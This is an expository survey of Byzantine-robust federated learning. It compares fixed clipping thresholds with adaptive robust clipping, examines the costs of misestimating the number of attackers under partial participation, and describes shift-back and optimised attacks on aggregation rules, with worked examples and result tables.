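Centered clipping relies on clipping alone, but many experiments use clipping only as a preliminary step. The server shortens every vector above a fixed length, then passes the results to a robust rule such as the trimmed mean. The choice of threshold still matters, because a fixed value that stops one attack can fail against another, as the MNIST results in *Adaptive Gradient Clipping* showed. Allouah and colleagues instead propose that the server compute the threshold in every round from the lengths of the vectors it receives. Some of those vectors come from attackers, so the defence depends on how far attackers can move the threshold.

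### Clipping before the robust rule

For a fixed length $C$, the server replaces each vector $x$ with

$$\mathrm{clip}_C(x)=\min\!\left(1,\frac{C}{\lVert x\rVert}\right)x.$$

With a threshold of $C=2$, clipping shortens a vector of length 8 to length 2 without changing its direction, and leaves a vector of length 1 unchanged. If $C$ is very large, clipping has no effect, but the robust rule still protects the server.

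The experiments add a second preliminary step, nearest-neighbour mixing, which comes from *Fixing by Mixing*. The server replaces each vector with the average of the $n-f$ vectors closest to it, including itself. This makes the honest vectors more alike, which helps when workers hold different kinds of data. After mixing, the server applies the trimmed mean or another rule.

Three earlier papers, including *Fixing by Mixing*, clipped at a fixed threshold in their experiments without formally justifying it. Allouah and colleagues, some of whom wrote those papers, now say that the practical success of robust training had "unknowingly relied" on clipping. *Byzantine-Robust Gossip* (2024) argues that choosing the threshold is the core of any robust algorithm based on clipping, and compares it to choosing step sizes in ordinary training.

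### Four thresholds on MNIST

The main test trains a small image-recognition network on MNIST with 15 workers, three or four of them Byzantine. Honest workers use batches of 25 images and worker momentum with $\beta=0.9$. Training lasts 1,000 rounds at a learning rate of 0.1. The server clips at a threshold of 0.02, 0.2, 2 or 20, or does not clip, and then applies mixing and a trimmed mean.

The workers' data differ at a moderate, high or extreme level. At the first two levels, a random draw decides how much of each digit a worker gets, and smaller values of the parameter $\alpha$ make the shares more lopsided ($\alpha=1$ is moderate and $\alpha=0.1$ is high). At the extreme level, the researchers sort the images by digit and cut the list into equal blocks, so most honest workers see only one or two digits. The attackers use sign-flipping, label-flipping, the mimic attack, IPM and ALIE. Without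 attackers, ordinary training reaches at least 98.5% accuracy at all three levels.

No fixed threshold did well everywhere. With three attackers, a threshold of 2 was the best of the four at high heterogeneity, but its worst-case accuracy was only 25% at the extreme level. The choice mattered little only at the moderate level, where thresholds of 2 and 20 and no clipping all gave similar results.

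The two smallest thresholds didn't get a fair test, because the learning rate stayed at 0.1. If the server cuts every vector to length 0.02, one step moves the model by about 0.002, and 1,000 steps move it by about 2 at most. Once $C$ is below the length of every vector, lowering it further has the same effect as lowering the learning rate, so a defender could compensate by raising the rate.

### Sign-flipping and label-flipping at a threshold of 2

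Label-flipping made training collapse at $C=2$ and sign-flipping didn't, in runs with ten honest workers, three attackers and extreme heterogeneity.

A likely explanation is that clipping both reduces the honest workers' disagreement and distorts their mean. Suppose that, for a single parameter, five of ten honest workers send 10 and the other five send −5. Their mean is 2.5 and their variance is 56.25. After clipping at 2, they send 2 and −2, so the variance falls to 4 but the mean moves to 0.

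The variance is now 4. The squared error of a robust rule is at most $\kappa$ times the variance of the honest vectors, so the attackers have far less room. Allouah and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the honest mean is no longer than $C$, clipping lowers the honest variance by at least

$$\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\ \text{clipped}}(\lVert x_i\rVert-C)^2,$$

where the sum runs over the honest vectors that the server clips.

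But the mean of the honest updates has also changed, from 2.5 to 0. The two groups' updates now cancel, so the three attackers decide which way the model moves.

Under sign-flipping, the reduced variance probably matters more. The attackers in these tests send the negative of the honest mean. When workers hold different digits, their gradients partly cancel, so this vector is short and lies among the honest ones, and a robust rule can hardly distinguish it from them. In the example it is −2.5, between honest gradients of −5 and 10. Clipping barely shortens it but brings the honest vectors closer together.

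Under label-flipping, the distortion seems to matter more. *The Vital Role of Gradient Clipping in Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the same work, gives a reason why small thresholds fail when workers hold very different data. Attacks do more damage there, so the honest gradients grow, and a threshold that doesn't grow with them introduces a bias. When the model gets a worker's digit wrong, that worker sends a long gradient whose length shows how large a correction the digit needs, and clipping at 2 removes this information.

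The attackers' own vectors don't stand out much under label-flipping. *Secure and Private Federated Learning* (2025) reports that on MNIST, label-flipped updates can look so similar to honest ones that rules related to Krum select them by mistake, while the plain average is affected less. This explanation fits the results, but the experiments don't separate the two effects of clipping, so it is plausible but not demonstrated.

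### Why no fixed length is robust

The proof that a fixed $C$ fails takes only a few lines. Let $F$ be an $(f,\kappa)$-robust rule.

1. Suppose all $n-f$ honest workers send the same vector $x$, and its length is $2C$.
2. The honest variance is zero, so a robust rule must return exactly $x$.
3. Clipping turns every honest vector into $x/2$.
4. These clipped vectors also have zero variance, so $F$, being robust, returns exactly $x/2$.

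The combination of clipping and $F$ therefore returns $x/2$ instead of $x$, even if the attackers do nothing. No value of $\kappa$ can fix this, because $\kappa$ multiplies zero.

The threshold here is too small, whereas in the counterexample for centered clipping in *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum*, the radius is too large and the attackers' vectors pass through unclipped. A defender can't be sure in advance that the threshold will be large enough without knowing how long honest gradients will get.

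The lemma alone doesn't imply that training will fail. In the counterexample the output has the right direction and half the right length, so the model still improves, but more slowly. This kind of clipping is a standard way to handle occasional huge gradients in ordinary deep learning. The serious damage comes when honest vectors differ in both direction and length, as in the example with 10 and −5.

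### Adaptive Robust Clipping

Adaptive Robust Clipping, or ARC, chooses the threshold by rank. In each round the server does the following:

1. It sorts the $n$ vectors by length.
2. It computes $k=\lfloor 2f(n-f)/n\rfloor$, where the brackets mean rounding down.
3. It shortens the $k$ longest vectors to the length of the next longest, number $k+1$.

For 15 workers and $f=3$, the formula gives $2\times3\times12/15=4.8$, which rounds down to $k=4$. The server shortens the four longest vectors to the length of the fifth longest. With $f=4$, it shortens the five longest to the length of the sixth longest.

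Suppose the 12 honest vectors have lengths 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 9, and the three attackers send vectors of length 1,000. The fifth-longest of the 15 vectors has length 7, so the threshold is 7. The server shortens the attackers' three vectors and the honest vector of length 9. The result would be the same if the attackers sent vectors of length 1,000,000.

The same argument works whenever $f<n/2$. Then $2(n-f)/n$ is greater than 1, so $2f(n-f)/n$ is greater than $f$, and $k$ is at least $f$. The $k+1$ longest vectors therefore include at least one honest vector. The threshold is the shortest of these $k+1$ lengths, so it can't exceed the longest honest length.

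The older rules lack this cap. Allouah and colleagues give an example in which the honest vectors are (0, 1) and (1, 0) and an attacker sends (1, 1). The coordinate-wise median is then (1, 1), which has length 1.41, while both honest vectors have length 1. With $f=1$, ARC first shortens the attacker's vector to (0.71, 0.71), so the median has length 1.

Attackers can also lower the threshold, but only to a limited extent. If the three attackers in the example send zeros, the five longest vectors are 9, 7, 6, 5 and 4, so the threshold drops to 4 and the server shortens four honest vectors. With 15 workers and $f=3$, the threshold always lies between the fifth-longest and the second-longest honest length. Because $k$ is smaller than $n-f$, at least one honest vector always keeps its full length. The counterexample for fixed thresholds therefore does not apply here, since if all honest vectors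 have the same length, the threshold is never below that length and the server shortens none of them.

How well a threshold computed from the updates resists attack depends on which rank among their lengths it uses. *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (2025) uses two bounds, and shortens updates that exceed the first to the second, which is the smallest length among all $n$ workers' updates. As printed, this rule lets one attacker send an update close to zero and so shrink every update above the first bound to almost nothing. According to Allouah and colleagues, some earlier schemes resembling ARC had guarantees only for strongly convex losses, and others needed prior knowledge of how honest gradients are distributed.

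ARC does contain one fixed number, the 2 in the formula for $k$. The robustness guarantee holds for any value from 0 to 2, and Allouah and colleagues chose 2 because it performed best in their experiments. A better reason is that only 2 avoids two problems for every $n$ and every $f$ below $n/2$. With a factor of 1, 15 workers and $f=3$, $k$ would be 2, so the threshold would be the third-longest length, which three attackers could make as large as they liked. A factor above 2 could let the server shorten every honest vector when $f$ is close to half of $n$. The choice of 2 therefore follows from the formula and doesn't depend on the attack.

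### What the guarantee costs

If $F$ is $(f,\kappa)$-robust, then ARC followed by $F$ is robust with the constant

$$\kappa+\frac{2f}{n-2f}.$$

The extra term comes from the honest vectors that the server shortens. If it shortens $s$ of the $n-f$ honest vectors, the proof adds $s/(n-f-s)$ to $\kappa$. Since $s$ is at most $2f(n-f)/n$, this ratio is at most $2f/(n-2f)$.

For 15 workers and $f=3$, the extra term is 0.67. With nearest-neighbour mixing, the proven value of $\kappa$ for the four rules in the experiments is about 5.6, so ARC raises it to about 6.2. At worst ARC triples $\kappa$, because every rule has $\kappa\ge f/(n-2f)$. ARC keeps the robustness guarantee but makes it slightly weaker, so any improvement in accuracy must come from something the guarantee doesn't measure.

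### Accuracy with and without ARC

On MNIST with 15 workers, ARC matched or beat the best fixed threshold in every configuration. With three attackers and extreme heterogeneity, its worst-case accuracy was 75%, compared with 25% for a fixed threshold of $C=2$. Unlike a fixed threshold, the computed one fell during training under all the attacks shown, as gradients do when a model converges, and rose whenever the honest mean grew.

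Other tests compared ARC with no clipping, using ten honest workers. On extremely heterogeneous data with a single attacker, the trimmed mean and the geometric median had a worst-case accuracy of only about 15% without clipping, but both exceeded 85% with ARC. On highly heterogeneous data, ARC raised worst-case accuracy from below 65% to nearly 98%. On less heterogeneous data ($\alpha=0.5$), ARC made little difference with up to three attackers, but with seven it raised accuracy from below 40% to above 80%.

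The CIFAR-10 tests used 16 honest workers. Multi-Krum, in the last row below, is a version of Krum that averages several low-scoring vectors instead of picking one.

| Rule, after mixing | 1 attacker, $\alpha=0.2$ | 1 attacker, $\alpha=0.075$ | 2 attackers, $\alpha=0.2$ | 3 attackers, $\alpha=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 51.6 / 67.8 | 40.7 / 60.5 | 44.3 / 53.0 | 52.0 / 55.4 |
| Geometric median | 41.2 / 67.0 | 16.0 / 60.0 | 33.8 / 50.2 | 50.9 / 49.6 |
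| Coordinate-wise median | 43.4 / 69.4 | 13.7 / 62.7 | 32.6 / 49.7 | 48.7 / 62.7 |
| Multi-Krum | 50.9 / 68.7 | 40.5 / 59.9 | 45.0 / 51.9 | 50.3 / 50.2 |

*Worst-case accuracy in percent over five attacks, without ARC / with ARC. Averages of five runs.*

Training without attackers reached 76.5% at $\alpha=0.2$ and 70% at $\alpha=0.075$, so with one attacker ARC recovered most of the lost accuracy. The gains were smaller with more attackers, and with three the geometric median and Multi-Krum gained nothing. In a larger system with 33 honest workers and two or three attackers, ARC added 6 to 14 points for every rule.

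ARC does very little in the first two columns. For 17 workers and $f=1$, $k$ is 1, so the server only shortens the longest vector to the length of the second longest. That alone raised the geometric median from 16% to 60%, so most of the damage without clipping must come from one overlong vector. When honest workers disagree strongly, a robust rule apparently fails to separate such a vector from the honest ones, but capping its length limits the damage.

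Another CIFAR-10 test compared ARC with fixed thresholds under each attack. It used a larger network and nine workers, two of them Byzantine, and the data differed moderately from worker to worker.

| Attack | $C=0.05$ | $C=0.5$ | $C=5$ | $C=50$ | No clipping | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPM | 26.4 | 52.6 | 76.4 | 47.0 | 43.0 | 79.1 |
| ALIE | 34.6 | 43.3 | 47.2 | 47.2 | 47.2 | 51.8 |
| Label-flipping | 33.7 | 58.4 | 83.6 | 85.7 | 85.9 | 81.5 |
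| Sign-flipping | 32.3 | 57.9 | 77.2 | 68.6 | 66.4 | 82.0 |
| Mimic | 38.2 | 68.3 | 85.6 | 85.7 | 85.7 | 85.4 |
| Lowest | 26.4 | 43.3 | 47.2 | 47.0 | 43.0 | 51.8 |

*Highest accuracy in percent during training with mixing and a trimmed mean. Averages of five runs.*

On this task, the best fixed threshold hardly depends on the attack. A defender who always used 5 would come within 2.3 points of the best fixed threshold in every row. Tuning the threshold for each attack would not improve the reported worst case, which is 47.2% either way. The collapse on MNIST is therefore not typical of every task, and the choice of threshold seems to matter much less with moderately different data. The defender would still have to find a good value, since a threshold of 50 loses 29 points under IPM.

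ARC isn't the best option in every row either. Under label-flipping it reached 81.5%, while no clipping reached 85.9%. With nine workers and $f=2$, ARC always shortens three vectors, even if none are too long, and here that did more harm than good. ARC's lead in the bottom row is also modest, at 4.6 points under ALIE, while results varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 3.5. ALIE's shifts are small, so limiting their length has little effect. With the coordinate-wise median, ARC's worst-case lead in the same comparison was larger, 54.6% to 47.4%.

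### The starting point

Allouah and colleagues attribute ARC's success to the model's starting point. The cap keeps each training step no longer than the learning rate times the longest honest gradient, so attackers can't push the model into a distant region where gradients are huge. If the honest gradients are short at the start, they can only grow at a limited rate.

Their theorem turns this into a better error bound. It describes heterogeneity by two constants, $G$ and $B$, such that the variance of the honest gradients is at most $G^2+B^2\lVert\nabla\mathcal L\rVert^2$. An earlier result says that, from an arbitrary starting point, no algorithm can guarantee any error bound once the fraction of attackers reaches $1/(2+B^2)$. For $B=1$ this breakdown point is one third. Below it, the guaranteed error can't be smaller than

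$$\frac14\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\,G^2.$$

If the honest workers' gradients are bounded at the start of training, ARC can beat this limit when the fraction of attackers is just below the breakdown point, and it has some guarantee for any fraction below one half.

However, the theorem can't explain the experimental results. The improvement applies only when $f$ lies in a range below the breakdown point, and the theorem's constants make that range narrower than $n/1{,}280$. For 15 workers, this is about a hundredth of a worker. Allouah and colleagues acknowledge that in small systems at most one value of $f$ can fall in the range. Above the breakdown point, the theorem's bound on the squared gradient is more than $80G^2$, which is too loose to be of much practical use.

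Their experiment on the starting point is more informative. They multiplied the network's usual initial parameters by a factor from 1 to 5 and trained on MNIST with ten honest workers and one attacker. When the workers' data differed extremely, ARC raised accuracy by about 70 points at a factor of 1. Its accuracy declined noticeably from a factor of 4, and at 5 it was about 10%, no better than without clipping. But ordinary training without attackers did just as badly at 5. Needing a good starting point is therefore a mild requirement, since a model that starts badly enough to make ARC fail wouldn't learn well even without attackers.

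### Attacks that the tests leave out

The five attacks are stronger than the fixed versions in many earlier papers. For IPM and ALIE, the attackers try a range of strengths in every round and use the one that moves the server's actual output furthest from the honest mean, so their choice of strength takes ARC into account. But the direction still comes from the original formulas, and the search considers only one round at a time. Xie and colleagues also rejected distance as a measure, and a strength that maximizes it in each round may not do the most damage over a whole run.

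None of the five attacks tested is designed to manipulate the threshold. If the vectors in the example with 12 honest lengths all point the same way, their mean has length 3.92. Attackers who send zeros lower the threshold to 4, and the honest mean after clipping falls to 3. The guarantee limits this loss in proportion to the honest variance, which is large when workers' data differ widely. Clipping shrinks the longest gradients most, and these often come from workers whose data the model handles worst. Attackers could combine this with a push in a fixed direction and repeat it every round. The tests also leave out relocated orthogonal perturbation.

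Later work has built on ARC's cap. *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Online Resource Allocation* (2025) applies ARC in a network without a server and then clips again around each worker's own value. Its proof relies on ARC leaving no message longer than the longest honest one. The ByzFL library includes both fixed clipping and ARC, along with the attacks that adjust their strength. González and colleagues used it to demonstrate a trimmed mean with clipping and mixing, with ten honest workers and two attackers on very different data. This defence did well under the adjusted version of ALIE but worse under two other attacks. ByzFL shares three authors with the ARC paper, so it isn't an independent test.

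A fixed threshold has an advantage over ARC because attackers can't move it. This matters in large federated systems, where the server picks a few workers each round and most of those picked may be attackers. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) studies an attack in which the attackers wait until they have a majority, then send the vector that returns the model to its starting point. On MNIST with 20 workers, five of them malicious, no robust rule withstood this attack without clipping. According to the same work, however, other attacks might hurt methods with clipping more than those without it. ARC would give little protection in a round with a malicious majority. With 15 workers and an assumed $f$ of 3, five attackers could set the threshold themselves by sending the five longest updates.

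## The assumed number of attackers as a setting

ARC takes its threshold from the updates, but the rank it uses depends on $f$, the number of Byzantine workers. The trimmed mean and Krum also need $f$. The defender can't observe $f$, because attackers don't identify themselves and an honest worker with unusual data may look like one of them. In practice the defender uses a guess, $\hat f$.

### Ten values and five guesses

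Ten workers each send a value for one parameter. Seven are honest and send 0, 1, 2, 3, 11, 12 and 13, which have a mean of 6. The other three are attackers and send 100. If these three were honest instead, they would send 1, 2 and 4, and the mean of all ten values would be 4.9. The trimmed mean drops the $\hat f$ smallest and the $\hat f$ largest values.

| Assumed number $\hat f$ | Three attackers (honest mean: 6) | No attackers (honest mean: 4.9) |
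|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.2 | 4.9 |
| 1 | 30.25 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 23.5 | 3.83 |
| 3 | 9.75 | 2.75 |
| 4 | 11.5 | 2.5 |

With $\hat f=2$, one of the 100s remains, with a weight of one sixth. If the attackers sent a million instead of 100, the result would exceed 166,000, while the results for $\hat f=3$ and $\hat f=4$ would stay the same. A guess of 4 is therefore safe, but it leaves only 11 and 12 to average, which puts the result further from 6 than with the correct guess.

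Without attackers, every increase in $\hat f$ moves the result further from the mean. Trimming removes the values 11, 12 and 13, which come from honest workers holding data that the others lack. If the honest values were symmetric around their mean, trimming would leave the result at the mean, so the error caused by setting $\hat f$ too high depends on how the workers' data differ.

### What a wrong guess costs

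Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, prove that an underestimate can make training diverge. In their example, every honest worker has the loss $w^2/2$, so the best value of the parameter $w$ is 0. The attackers send values that exceed the honest ones by an amount that grows with the round number $t$. Because the trimmed mean drops too few values, some of these survive, and the parameter after round $t$ is at least

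$$\frac{f-\hat f}{n-2\hat f}\,t.$$

With ten workers, three attackers and a guess of two, this is $t/6$, so the parameter reaches at least 100 by round 600. No starting point or constant learning rate prevents this.

The theorem doesn't show that every rule fails in this way. The coordinate-wise median, for example, has no $\hat f$ to underestimate. Krum does use $\hat f$, and if the guess is too low, it counts too many neighbours, which allows the collusion that its limit on neighbours is meant to prevent.

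An overestimate is safe in the sense that a rule built for $\hat f$ attackers also tolerates fewer, with the same robustness constant $\kappa$. But Chen and colleagues prove that for any such rule

$$\kappa\ge\frac{\hat f}{n-f-\hat f}.$$

For $\hat f=f$, this is the bound $f/(n-2f)$ from *Fixing by Mixing*, and it holds for the same reason. When all other workers agree, the rule must ignore $\hat f$ workers that disagree, even if they are honest, because they might be attackers.

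The same thing happens over a whole training run. If $\hat f=4$ and six of ten workers have their lowest loss at 0 and four at −1, the model ends at 0 instead of at −0.4, the best value for all ten. In this proof any Byzantine workers follow the protocol, so the error comes entirely from the defence ignoring a minority.

Chen and colleagues also show that Krum with nearest-neighbour mixing comes within a factor of 84 of the lower bound on $\kappa$. For training, the long-run upper bound includes a further factor of 90, so it is 7,560 times the lower bound. The theory therefore predicts how the error grows with $\hat f$ but only loosely bounds its size.

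The experiments used ResNet-20, trained on CIFAR-10 with 16 workers and a trimmed mean, with either no attackers or four.

| $\hat f$ | No attackers, very unequal data | No attackers, similar data | 4 attackers, very unequal data | 4 attackers, similar data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6 | 80.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 62.3 | 79.5 | 12.9 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 51.9 | 78.3 | 11.5 | 25.7 |
| 4 | 48.5 | 77.9 | 54.6 | 75.8 |
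| 5 | 47.3 | 77.7 | 49.8 | 75.8 |
| 7 | 43.4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 74.0 |

*Accuracy in percent. The data are split with $\alpha=0.1$ (very unequal) or $\alpha=10$ (similar).*

Assuming three attackers when there are four loses 43 to 50 points, while assuming five loses at most 5 points. A defender who is unsure should therefore guess high. The highest guess loses little when the workers' data are similar, but it loses 22 points when the data are very unequal, even if there are no attackers.

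On very unequal data with $\hat f=4$, accuracy is higher with four attackers than with none. This is probably because the attackers send only random noise. Their values are usually the extreme ones, so the trimming removes them instead of honest values. Noise is also the easiest attack to trim. Against ALIE, whose values lie among the honest ones, an overestimate might reduce accuracy more than it does here.

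### The price of robustness when nobody attacks

Most systems probably face no attackers most of the time. *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning* (Yang, Shi and Li, 2025) proves that, even without attackers, a rule's worst-case error grows with the number of attackers it can tolerate. For a rule that tolerates $\hat f$ attackers among $n$ workers, the smallest possible constant in the worst-case error is $\hat f/(n-\hat f)$, which the trimmed mean achieves. With 20 workers, the constant is 0.05 for $\hat f=1$, 0.33 for $\hat f=5$ and 0.82 for $\hat f=9$.

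For the coordinate-wise median with 20 workers, the constant is 0.82, the same as for a trimmed mean set to assume the maximum number of attackers. For the geometric median it is 1. These rules don't require the defender to guess the number of attackers, but their worst-case penalty is always that of the most cautious guess.

A summary in Nanjing University's *ICML 2025 Accepted Papers* (2025) suggests applying this work by using a robust rule for most of training, then switching to plain averaging near the end if the cluster is healthy. This is reasonable for hardware faults, which aren't timed to exploit the switch. But switching amounts to setting $\hat f=0$ based on how the workers have behaved, and attackers can behave honestly until then. After the switch, a single attacker can set the average to any vector in one round.

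### Guessing the maximum, or not guessing

Wang and colleagues recommend setting the assumed number of attackers to the largest a rule can tolerate, $\lfloor(n-1)/2\rfloor$, which is 9 for 20 workers. In their MNIST experiments, the truncated-quadratic rule did about as well with this value as with the true number $f$ under every attack, while the trimmed mean and Krum did poorly under some attacks.

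The formulas suggest why. If the true number is 5 and the defender enters 9, the trimmed mean averages two values per parameter instead of ten. In the truncated-quadratic rule, $\hat f$ only affects the radius, which shrinks by about a third for the same estimates of the mean and variance. Krum suffers for another reason. With 11 workers and $\hat f=5$, it counts only four neighbours, so five attackers who send identical vectors all score zero and win from any position. (Krum's proof doesn't cover this value.)

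The theory gives the recommendation much less support than the experiments do. For the truncated-quadratic rule, the proven constant is

$$\kappa=\frac{4\delta}{1-2\sqrt{\delta(1-\delta)}}.$$

It rises from 7.5 with 5 attackers among 20 to about 359 with 9. A defender who always assumes the maximum still has a guarantee, but it is nearly 50 times weaker than the guarantee for 5 attackers.

Other methods don't take $f$ as an input. SafeguardSGD's published rule relies only on an honest majority. *Bant* (2025) relies on a trial function, a loss that the server can evaluate itself. In one version, Autobant, the server searches for the worker weights that minimize the next model's trial loss. A single honest worker can in principle receive all the weight, however many attackers there are. This replaces the assumption about $f$ with the assumption that the trial function reflects the honest workers'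 learning objective. Because the weights must sum to one, the server still has to follow some of the attackers in a round with no honest workers.

### The number changes from round to round

Even a correct guess can become wrong. Attackers may take over more machines during training, or honest workers may leave, which raises the fraction of attackers. In large federated systems the number also changes constantly because only some workers take part in each round. If the server picks $k$ of $N$ workers at random, the chance of getting exactly $i$ attackers is

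$$\frac{\binom{f}{i}\binom{N-f}{k-i}}{\binom{N}{k}}.$$

Maric and Abbas (2026) use this formula in *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* to study how the risk accumulates over rounds. If each round independently has probability $P$ of including too many attackers, the probability of at least one such round in $W$ rounds is $1-(1-P)^W$, which approaches 1 as $W$ grows.

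Suppose 10 of 100 workers are Byzantine and the server picks 20 per round, so that the average round contains two attackers.

| $\hat f$ per round | Chance of more attackers in one round | Chance of this at least once in 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32% | nearly 100% |
| 5 | 0.39% | 98% |
| 6 | 0.039% | 32% |
| 7 | 0.0024% | 2.4% |

To keep the risk over the whole run below 5%, the defender has to assume 7 attackers, three and a half times the average. In a typical round with two attackers, assuming 7 raises the lower bound on $\kappa$ from 0.13 to 0.64. Random participation thus forces the defender to overestimate the number of attackers and accept the drawbacks of doing so. According to Chen and colleagues, a proof in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024) also requires the assumed fraction of attackers among the picked workers to be higher than the true fraction among all workers.

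The model isn't always ruined if the number of attackers exceeds $\hat f$ once. Maric and Abbas distinguish a broken guarantee from a failed training run, because whether training fails also depends on what the attackers send and on the state of the model.

A fixed $\hat f$ also fails when too few workers are available. A trimmed mean that drops 7 values at each end needs at least 15 workers, so if only 12 respond, it has nothing left to average. Maric and Abbas recommend adjusting the trimming to the number of workers participating and postponing rounds that have too few. For Krum, they suggest a minimum of $2\hat f+3$ workers.

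These calculations assume that attackers and honest workers are equally likely to take part. If attackers take part with probability $p_B$ and honest workers with probability $p_H$, the expected composition of a round gives an attacker fraction of

$$\frac{f\,p_B}{f\,p_B+(N-f)\,p_H}.$$

If 10 of 100 workers are attackers who are always online, and the honest workers are online 10% of the time, attackers make up 10/19, or 53%, of the workers in an average round. They gain this majority without taking over any more machines. Maric and Abbas propose limiting the influence of workers who take part unusually often, which would help. But attackers could respond by joining only when few honest workers are online.

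### The shift-back attack

A single round with a majority is enough for the shift-back attack, which *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* tested on MNIST. Once the attackers outnumber the honest workers in a round, all of them send

$$x_0-x_t,$$

the starting model minus the current one. In a system where workers send model changes, the median and similar rules return whatever an identical majority sends. The server adds this vector to the current model, and $x_t+(x_0-x_t)=x_0$. All progress is lost. (If workers send gradients, $(x_t-x_0)/\gamma$ has the same effect.) The attackers need to remember the first model, but they don't need to know $\hat f$ or have any data.

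Suppose the server picks four of the 20 workers in that test each round. Five of the 20 are malicious, so the probability that at least three of the four are attackers is 155/4,845, or 3.2%. The model would return to its starting point every 31 rounds on average. A better guess of $f$ can't prevent this because, as *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* notes, no rule that sees only the current round's vectors can reliably tell attackers from honest workers once the attackers are the majority.

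Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once*, limit what such a majority can do. In their method, Byz-VR-MARINA-PP, the server keeps a running estimate $g_t$ of the gradient. After the step $x_{t+1}=x_t-\gamma g_t$, most rounds go like this:

1. The server picks a small group of workers.
2. Each worker computes how much its gradient differs between the new model and the old one, and sends the difference.
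3. The server shortens every difference to a length of at most $\alpha\lVert x_{t+1}-x_t\rVert$.
4. It combines the differences with a robust rule and adds the result to $g_t$.

The threshold follows from a standard assumption that the honest gradients change by at most $L$ times the distance the model moves. Under this assumption, the server never shortens an honest difference when $\alpha=L$, unless workers compress their messages. The attackers' vectors can't be longer than $\alpha\gamma\lVert g_t\rVert$, which is a tenth of the length of $g_t$ when $\alpha=L$ and the learning rate $\gamma$ is $0.1/L$. With these settings, a group made up entirely of attackers can change the estimate by at most 10%, as long as the robust rule never returns a vector longer than its longest input.

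Occasionally the server replaces $g_t$ with a robust aggregate of full gradients from a larger group of workers. It doesn't clip these gradients, so the larger group needs an honest majority. Each worker in it must also go through all its data. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* argues that methods of this kind are inefficient for deep learning because they need full gradients or large batches.

Malinovsky and colleagues also propose adding clipping to other robust methods, but as a heuristic without the same proof. Suppose the model has moved 10 units from its starting point, its last step had length 0.05, and the server limits each step to twice the length of the last one. A shift-back vector of length 10 then moves the model by only 0.1. But this longer step also doubles the limit for the next round, so five attacker majorities in a row could move the model by 3.1. With a 3.2% chance of an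 attacker majority per round, five in a row would be extremely rare. A factor of 1 would prevent this growth, but it would also prevent honest steps from getting longer. The defender still has to choose the factor, which depends on how quickly steps change in normal training, not on the attack.

### A stated limit or a guess

Theorists usually treat $f$ as part of the threat model. The main argument for doing so is that attackers can't raise $f$ just by changing tactics. *Byzantine Failures Harm the Generalization of Robust Distributed Learning Algorithms* (2025) follows the usual convention that at most $f$ workers misbehave, and exactly $f$ do in the worst case. Methods that don't require $f$ still need some assumption, such as an honest majority or a reliable trial function.

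How well the convention fits depends on who can join. Twelve hospitals that have signed a contract can defend the claim that at most two will misbehave. In an open network, where one person can register a thousand accounts, any such number is a guess, and an attacker can easily exceed it. An assumed number of attackers per round is even harder to defend, because attackers can influence it by choosing when to participate. It therefore seems right to treat $f$ as part of the threat model when it is the total number of attackers in a closed group, provided the defender fixes $\hat f$ in advance and accepts the drawbacks of a cautious value.

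Many experiments give the defence the exact number of simulated attackers, as *Learning from History* did when it set the trimming level equal to the fraction of attackers. A real defender doesn't know this number. A fairer test would fix the assumed number, $\hat f$, and try every true number from 0 to $\hat f$. In the CIFAR-10 experiments with very unequal data, the trimmed mean with $\hat f=4$ reached 54.6% against four attackers but only 48.5% with none. A test limited to the matching case would have missed the lower figure.

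## Attacks computed against a known defence

The attackers in the CIFAR-10 tests of $\hat f$ sent only random noise, which a trimmed mean removes easily. An attacker who knows the server's rule can do far more damage by testing candidate vectors on a copy of the rule and sending the most harmful one that gets through.

### The largest step the server accepts

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, in *Manipulating the Byzantine* (2021), wrote the attackers' task as an optimisation problem. Let $\bar g$ be the mean of the honest vectors and $p$ a harmful direction, such as the reverse of $\bar g$. All $f$ attackers send the same vector $u$ and choose the step size $\gamma$ that moves the server's output furthest from $\bar g$:

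$$\max_{\gamma}\;\bigl\lVert \bar g-\mathrm{Agg}(\underbrace{u,\dots,u}_{f},\,g_{f+1},\dots,g_n)\bigr\rVert,\qquad u=\bar g+\gamma p.$$

The attackers fix $p$ and search only for $\gamma$. Optimising $p$ too would be better, but most robust rules aren't differentiable, so the usual methods for finding a good direction don't work.

Suppose the server discards every value more than 4 away from the median and averages the rest. Five honest workers send 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, with a mean of 5, and two attackers want to pull the average down.

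1. Both attackers send $5-\gamma$. If this is below 3, the median of all seven values is 4.
2. The server then accepts values from 0 to 8.
3. The largest accepted step is therefore $\gamma=5$, and both attackers send 0.
4. The server averages all seven values and gets 25/7, or 3.57.

With $\gamma=5.1$, the server would reject both attackers and return exactly 5. Sign-flipping fails the same way because −5 is far outside the limit. The server accepts the ALIE attack, but ALIE's formula allows a shift of only 0.25 standard deviations here, so the attackers send 4.65 and the average falls to 4.90. The computed attack moves the average 14 times as far as ALIE does.

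Tightening the threshold to 2.5 doesn't help. The server then accepts values from 1.5 to 6.5, so the attackers send 1.5. The honest 7 is now too far from the median, which the attackers have lowered, so the server discards it. The average is 3.5, slightly worse than before.

For more complicated rules, the attackers find $\gamma$ by trial. They start with a guess, increase it if the rule accepts the vector, decrease it otherwise, and halve the size of the change each time. Starting from 8, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's algorithm would try 8, 6, 5, 5.5, 5.25 and so on, and settle on 5. (As printed, it can only reach values between half and one and a half times the first guess.)

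### Attacks tailored to each rule

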